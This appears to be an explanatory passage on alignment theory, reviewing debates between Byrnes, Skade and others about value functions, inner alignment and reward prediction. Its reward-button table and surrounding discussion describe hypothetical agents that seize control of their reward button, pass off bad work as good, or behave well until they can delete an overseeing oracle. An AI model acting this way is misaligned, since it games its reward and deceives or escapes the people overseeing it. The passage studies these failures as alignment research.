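Byrnes replied that the value function still matters in this comparison, because it makes the lower risk count in a project's favour. Skade did not fully accept this and thought the motivation might come from thoughts like "I'm thinking like the person I want to be". If so, the weight belongs to a way of thinking rather than the risk itself.

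Byrnes conceded that approval can support many different goals, since cultural norms are somewhat arbitrary. If an admired teacher tells a class that some goal is good, a student may keep pursuing it long after the course, because imagining the teacher's admiration is itself rewarding. Skade found it strange that evolution would reward people for imagining admiration. A reward for actually impressing people seemed enough to Skade, since the value function could learn to predict it. But Skade also thought that some people adopt the values of fictional characters, who can't admire anyone, and that Byrnes's version explains this better.

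A reader of another post by Byrnes described a position between the two. The reader said that a life goal starts as one way for a person to meet their needs. The person then comes to care about achieving the goal separately from their reasons for adopting it, and the planning part of the mind identifies with the goal more than with the needs. Byrnes replied that he and the reader probably agreed.

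An AGI may not have human social drives. Without them, the early steps of its long plans would have to get their value from another source, and an estimate from the world model is an obvious candidate. Skade's concession about people therefore leaves much of the original argument about AGI unaffected.

### Inner alignment as accurate prediction

Skade pressed these points because of how Byrnes defined "inner alignment". Byrnes divides the problem of giving an AGI the intended goals into two parts. Outer alignment means the reward function's rewards match what the designers want. Inner alignment means the learned value function's scores for plans agree with the reward those plans eventually bring. Outer alignment has failed if an agent gets a reward for doing the wrong thing, and inner alignment has failed if it gets a reward for doing the right thing but did it for the wrong reason. The CoinRun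 agents that ran past the coin to the end of the level are an example of an inner alignment failure.

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term for cases in which one optimization process produces another (see *inner alignment*). Evolution, for example, favoured people who had many children, but it produced people who use birth control. Byrnes instead applies the term to the value function of a single agent.

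Skade had two objections to defining inner alignment by how accurately the value function predicts reward. First, if the world model's estimates determine the agent's choices, the value function could predict reward well in every situation so far while the world model represented a different goal. Second, it may not be clear what a correct prediction would be in new situations. If people reward the agent by judging its work, their judgments depend on their own beliefs, which may be false. On some questions, such as which programs a vast future computer should run, they would have to say that they don't know yet. Many value functions would agree with every judgment people have made so far but disagree with one another on these questions.

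A reward button makes the problem concrete. Suppose a person presses it whenever the agent has done a task well, and three agents learn to value slightly different things:

| Situation | Values "the button is pressed" | Values "a person chooses to press it" | Values "the task is done well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: good work, person presses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training: bad work, nobody presses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
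| Later: agent presses the button itself | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Later: agent passes off bad work as good | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three value functions fit the training data equally well. If the program gives a reward whenever the button goes down, the first also predicts reward correctly in both later situations. It therefore has the best inner alignment by Byrnes's definition, although it leads the agent to seek control of the button. The designers would prefer the third, even though it predicts reward least accurately.

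Byrnes had noticed this dilemma himself. If the value function becomes perfectly accurate, the agent will find a plan to hack its reward system very attractive, and if it doesn't become perfectly accurate, the agent is misaligned by definition. He resolves this by setting the definition aside and counting an update to the value function as good if it brings the agent's scores closer to what the designers intended, even if it makes predictions of reward less accurate. He still considers the division into inner and outer alignment a useful starting point, but doesn't expect the two halves to have separate solutions.

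Byrnes agreed with Skade's objection in spirit but put it differently. The code of an agent like AlphaZero defines the reward unambiguously. It also contains a value function, which starts out random and then outputs whatever its training has led it to output. Saying that this function is "supposed to" predict reward is like adding a comment to the code, which explains the update rule to a reader but has no effect on the agent. He expects the function's predictions to be fairly accurate in familiar situations and probably wrong in unfamiliar ones.

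Turner goes further in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, arguing that complete inner alignment is unnecessary, unnatural and very hard to achieve. Human values are the only human-compatible values known to have arisen in an intelligent mind, and Turner thinks they arose because people did not become fully aligned with their brains' reward circuits. Byrnes endorses the claim in the title.

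Skade's later introduction to alignment, *What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026), uses much of Byrnes's framework. It describes a model-based agent with a critic, or value function, that learns to predict reward. But it defines the main problem as getting the critic to give high values to outcomes people like and low values to outcomes they don't. By this standard, and by the one Byrnes uses to escape his dilemma, predicting reward accurately is at most a means to an end.

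### When is a value function correct?

Byrnes had changed his definition once before. In an earlier discussion, he described the inner alignment problem as the possibility that the value function differs from the reward function. He added that they must differ because they take different inputs. The reward function responds to what happens, while the value function can score an abstract idea such as "differentiate both sides of the equation".

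Another researcher objected that nobody wants a state's value to equal its reward. Suppose an agent's reward each second is its height in metres. At the top of a 3-metre slide, it gets 3 now and nothing once it reaches the bottom a second later. On a 1-metre platform, it gets 1 every second. Over ten seconds, the slide brings 3 and the platform brings 10, so the platform should have the higher value even though the top of the slide has the higher reward. A value function is correct if it solves the Bellman equation for the given rewards and world model.

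Byrnes answered that he had been thinking of long rollouts. The first time he puts on his shoes to go and buy candy, he does it because he imagines eating the candy ten minutes later, so the value function estimates the reward at that later moment. After many trips, putting on the shoes has a stored value, as taking out his phone does. The objector replied that the two functions differ even in the first case. For the same imagined trip, the reward function gives a number for every moment, while the value function gives one number for the whole trip and the slump that follows the candy. Byrnes conceded this and agreed to compare the value function with the expected sum of rewards instead.

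In Byrnes's current account, the value function predicts the next override, which is yet another target. As the jelly bean example showed, a prediction can be correct by this standard and still be wrong as an estimate of the return. Calling a value function "accurate" therefore has a definite meaning only when its target is specified.

In a related exchange with Byrnes, Skade imagined an all-knowing oracle that rates every action an agent might take, so that the agent needs no learned values and just picks the best one. Byrnes replied that one can't rate an action without knowing what the agent will do next. For example, whether "The" is a good way to start a sentence depends on the rest of the sentence. The oracle could work if the agent tried things at random and undid whatever the oracle rejected, but that agent would not be planning. An agent that does plan might behave well until it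 had a chance to delete the oracle, so its own values would still matter.

Average accuracy is not enough either, because a search can find the few plans that the value function overrates. In the earlier discussion, the objector suggested that an aligned value function should be reliably accurate, with almost no chance of a catastrophic mistake. Byrnes pointed out that even this may be the wrong requirement. Suppose an agent does nothing unless some plan scores above zero, and a certain disaster has a true value of −1,000. One value function scores it −1 and another scores it +1. Their errors, 999 and 1,001, are almost the same, but only an agent using the second might cause the disaster. An agent whose values were wrong in many ways could be safe if it scored every catastrophic plan below zero, and useful if it also scored some research above zero.

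### Values as something the agent infers

In a separate discussion with Byrnes, another alignment researcher proposed that an agent's values differ from its predictions of reward. In this proposal, values are quantities that the agent can't observe and has to infer. Rewards are evidence about them, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about an infection. A doctor who knows that the patient has just drunk hot tea will discount a high reading, and an agent can discount a reward in the same way.

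Suppose an agent is about to try an unfamiliar cake and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it is good by the agent's own values. A good cake would give a high reward with probability 0.9, and a bad one with probability 0.1. The agent eats the cake and gets a high reward. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the cake is good rises to

(0.3 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79

Now suppose the agent gives a drug the same 0.3 chance of being good, but knows that it acts directly on the reward system and will produce a high reward with probability 0.99 either way. The two 0.99s cancel, so the probability stays at 0.3. An agent that attaches weights to concepts, with a reward of 10 and a learning rate of 0.5, treats the two experiences alike:

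| | Before | After the cake | After the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the concept | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Inferred probability that it is good | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.30 |

The inferring agent still learns to predict reward, so after taking the drug it can predict the size of the drug's reward more accurately. But it keeps this prediction separate from its estimate of what is valuable, and it plans using the estimate of value. This separation would also avoid the dilemma about inner alignment, because the agent could predict perfectly that hacking its reward system would bring a huge reward and still have no motivation to do it.

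The protection depends on the agent knowing what caused the reward. If someone had secretly put the drug in the cake, the agent would have raised its estimate to 0.79. Once it discovered the trick, it could recalculate and return to 0.3 without eating more cake. The weight of 5 would stay until new experiences changed it.

Byrnes doubted that this could describe how the brain makes decisions. Some part of any agent must be connected to action, so that the agent does whatever that part scores highly. If that part is a hidden quantity in a learned world model, something has to pick it out from the many others as the agent's values, and the model might not contain a suitable quantity at all. In Byrnes's account, the value function lies outside the world model. A person's world model may also include a picture of their values, but that picture is separate from the values themselves, just as the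 model's picture of their arm is separate from the arm. He thinks that simple fish and very young children probably have a value function but no such picture of their values.

Byrnes also denied that his account has trouble explaining why he doesn't want to take heroin. As with cocaine, reading about the drug changes the weights very little. Even someone who has taken it can dislike the idea of being an addict. Byrnes treats "the feeling of the drug" and "myself taking the drug" as different thoughts, which can have opposite valences.

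The other researcher was persuaded by one of Byrnes's points, that people sometimes knowingly act against their values. This could not happen if estimated values controlled action directly, as the researcher had assumed, so something else must control it. The researcher did not yet know how the brain picks out the quantities that count as values, but guessed that this part of the world model has a lot of built-in structure.

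After this concession, an addict can crave a drug while judging it to be bad under both accounts. The accounts still differ on whether that judgment comes from more learned weights or from an inference that treats reward as evidence. The inferred values also need a way to affect what the person does. Skade's proposal would supply one, because an estimate in the world model can guide choices if the value function gives it enough weight. But that leaves Byrnes's question of how that weight arises and what keeps it there.

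### Observations that would separate the views

The participants argued mostly from introspection and everyday examples, but their views make different predictions. Varying the number of lives a plan could save would help test whether people's choices depend on weighted outcomes or on an estimate of expected utility. Varying the plan's probability of success would not help, because both kinds of score rise with it. If plan Y could save 2,000 people instead of 1,000, its expected lives saved would double from 100 to 200, while the weight of the imagined outcome might rise only slightly above 3. Choices that followed the doubled number in new situations would favour Skade's view.

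A second test would remove the approval of people the subjects admire. If subjects then stopped pursuing the plans they rated highest, even though their estimates had not changed, this would support Byrnes. If they kept going for years, the estimate would seem to have a weight that no longer depended on approval. The experimenters would also have to rule out imagined approval, which on Byrnes's account can come from a teacher who died long ago or a character in a novel.

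An artificial agent would be easier to test. Researchers could edit its internal estimate of expected utility and leave the rest of the thought alone, much as Hilton and colleagues removed the buzzsaw feature from the CoinRun agent. A large change in the plan's score would show that the value function relies on the estimate. Researchers could then let the agent keep learning on tasks where high estimates no longer led to reward. If Byrnes's reply is right, the value function would then give the estimate less weight. If the weight fell for short tasks but stayed high for long ones, Skade's worry would apply to the plans that matter most.

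The best evidence for the inferred-values view would come from telling people afterwards what had caused a reward. Suppose they learn that the cake contained a mild drug, which raised the chance of a high reward from a bad cake from 0.1 to 0.5 and had no effect on a good one. The estimate should then fall from 0.79 to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.35) = 0.44, more than two thirds of the way back to 0.30. If people's judgments of the cake shifted by amounts like this, depending on how much of the reward the drug explained, they would be treating reward as evidence. The stored weight would be the better explanation if the cake stayed just as attractive until they had eaten it several times without the drug. Craving and judgment could also differ, so an experiment would have to measure both what people say about the cake and how much of it they eat while distracted.
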